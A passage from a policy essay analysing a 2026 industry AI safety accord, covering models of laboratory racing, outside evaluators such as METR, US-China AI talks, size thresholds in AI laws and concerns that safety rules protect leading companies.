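Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not change each company's reasons for speed. In Gan's model of three equal laboratories, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard of the takeoff by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each laboratory ignoring the danger to the other two, and 0.0025 from its preference for being paid sooner. Audits remove none of these parts, but a common rule on speed would remove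 the first two, so the laboratories together would accept a month of delay for a benefit about 1/33 as large.

Audits could still make safety work more effective, but the laboratories would use part of the gain to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In Gan's model, they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since each company would still choose its own speed.

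The argument may understate what audits can do. The laboratories in Gan's model never have to stop to repair a fault, whereas the accord commits companies to fixing the problems their auditors find. Audits could also support a later agreement on speed, because outside evaluators can reveal secret progress, and Fudenberg and Koh found that revealing it could sustain pacing. But rivals would have to learn what the auditors found, and Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

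### Promises about evaluators and pace

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, two weeks before the accord, asked for more than the accord provided. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do so too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all voiced support for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

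The companies have done more to admit outside evaluators than to agree on a common pace, perhaps because admitting evaluators doesn't put a company behind its rivals, as slowing down alone would. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Experts told Reuters that the evaluators' independence is still a concern because the companies choose them.

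An earlier, separate investigation by METR shows why redactions matter. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that the information was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't judge how much each reason counted. Rivals thus learned that a leader was speeding up but could not check most of the key evidence, and the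 same problem would weaken any agreement between them.

Most of this acceleration came before Amodei's essay, so it does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. After the essay, the company paused releases and delayed a training run, but these steps do not bind anyone else.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord, which was later and weaker than the pledge, gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

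Meta has supported audits but not a common slowdown. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step. On 15 September, two weeks before the accord, he had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can decide when to wait. That may be enough when the danger comes from a fault in one company's model, but it does not address the pressure each company's speed puts on the others. Meta's leaders may not all agree. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people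 were to keep control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither government explained at the time what would count as an incident or who would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said the United States would not share its advances because it was far ahead.

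Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

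Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China has therefore received little of what weaker parties got from the three treaties. The United States has accepted no limit on its own development, and it is making chips harder to get. But the dialogue also requires little of China, which does not have to slow down or admit inspectors. The talks could still be useful, for example if the incident channel stopped one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, or if Chinese developers adopted better tests. Limiting the speed of development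 would require a different bargain. Chip controls might give the United States more time to respond to cheating, but they also give China less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind.

### Rules that apply only to large developers

Some laws handle inequality by exempting small companies. Illinois SB 315 applies only to large developers. The Decoder describes it as a transparency bill and reports that Anthropic backed it, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act instead bases its requirements mainly on the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, and providers of models that could cause large-scale harm have stricter ones, such as testing for and reducing serious risks. The table compares two laws with a proposal by Anthropic, as summarised by BestHub.

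| Rule | Computing used in training | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | Any |
| California SB 53, duties of large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

One argument for sparing small firms is cost. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on them, while one with $20 million would spend half. Small firms also rarely have enough chips to train the most dangerous models. The Montreal Protocol's exemption was similar, because it covered countries that were poor and did little damage.

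But a small company can still be close to the leader. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no product to sell would escape a revenue test, though Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would probably cover it. Thresholds based on training computation can also miss a trailing company. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, released in December 2024, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model performed close to leading American ones on many tests. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, but only after identifying it.

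Thresholds also become less useful as methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. A developer three years behind could then build today's most capable model without crossing the EU's threshold.

A revenue-based exemption could cover a hostile company that trails the leader by the intermediate distance *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds most dangerous. Exempting companies far behind would add little danger. Regulators could instead base exemptions on what a model can do. They use computing power because developers know how much they will use before training begins, but can test capabilities only once the model exists. As a compromise, regulators could spare small firms most of the paperwork but still require a short, publicly funded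 capability test.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fixed costs are harder for newcomers to bear, and a rule requiring approval before release adds a delay that a rich company can more easily withstand. The companies that signed the accord will meet regularly to set safety standards, so established developers may write rules that later competitors have to follow. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

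Amodei's current proposals make the objection more pressing. According to The Decoder, he wants outside experts to conduct compulsory tests and a government agency to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic is one of the leaders and could meet such requirements more easily than a new company.

In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. This is some evidence that he is sincere, although a company that expects to lead may also want rules early. The reply doesn't answer the part of the objection about effects, since a rule can keep out competitors whatever its supporters intended.

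Size thresholds address more of this concern, because the largest companies bear the costs and newcomers are exempt. But the burden then falls on companies about to cross the threshold, which may stop growing just below it or sell themselves to a larger rival. Increasing the duties in phases would reduce this problem.

Keeping out competitors might even make the race safer. In Gan's model, two laboratories each put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three laboratories, the share rises to 50 percent and the risk to 75 percent. With four, the share is 95 percent and the risk 81 percent. But the model leaves out prices and customers, so it can't show whether the extra safety would be worth the harm from having fewer competitors. A government could also slow all three laboratories with a common rule instead of removing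 one.

How a speed limit affects companies that are behind depends on its form. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the laggards would stay behind, much as Japan did under the naval ratios. If companies instead had to stop at a certain level of capability until safety research caught up, laggards could keep going until they reached it. The leader would lose its lead while it waited, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. A leading company would gain less commercially from this second kind of limit, so its support would be better evidence that it cared about safety.
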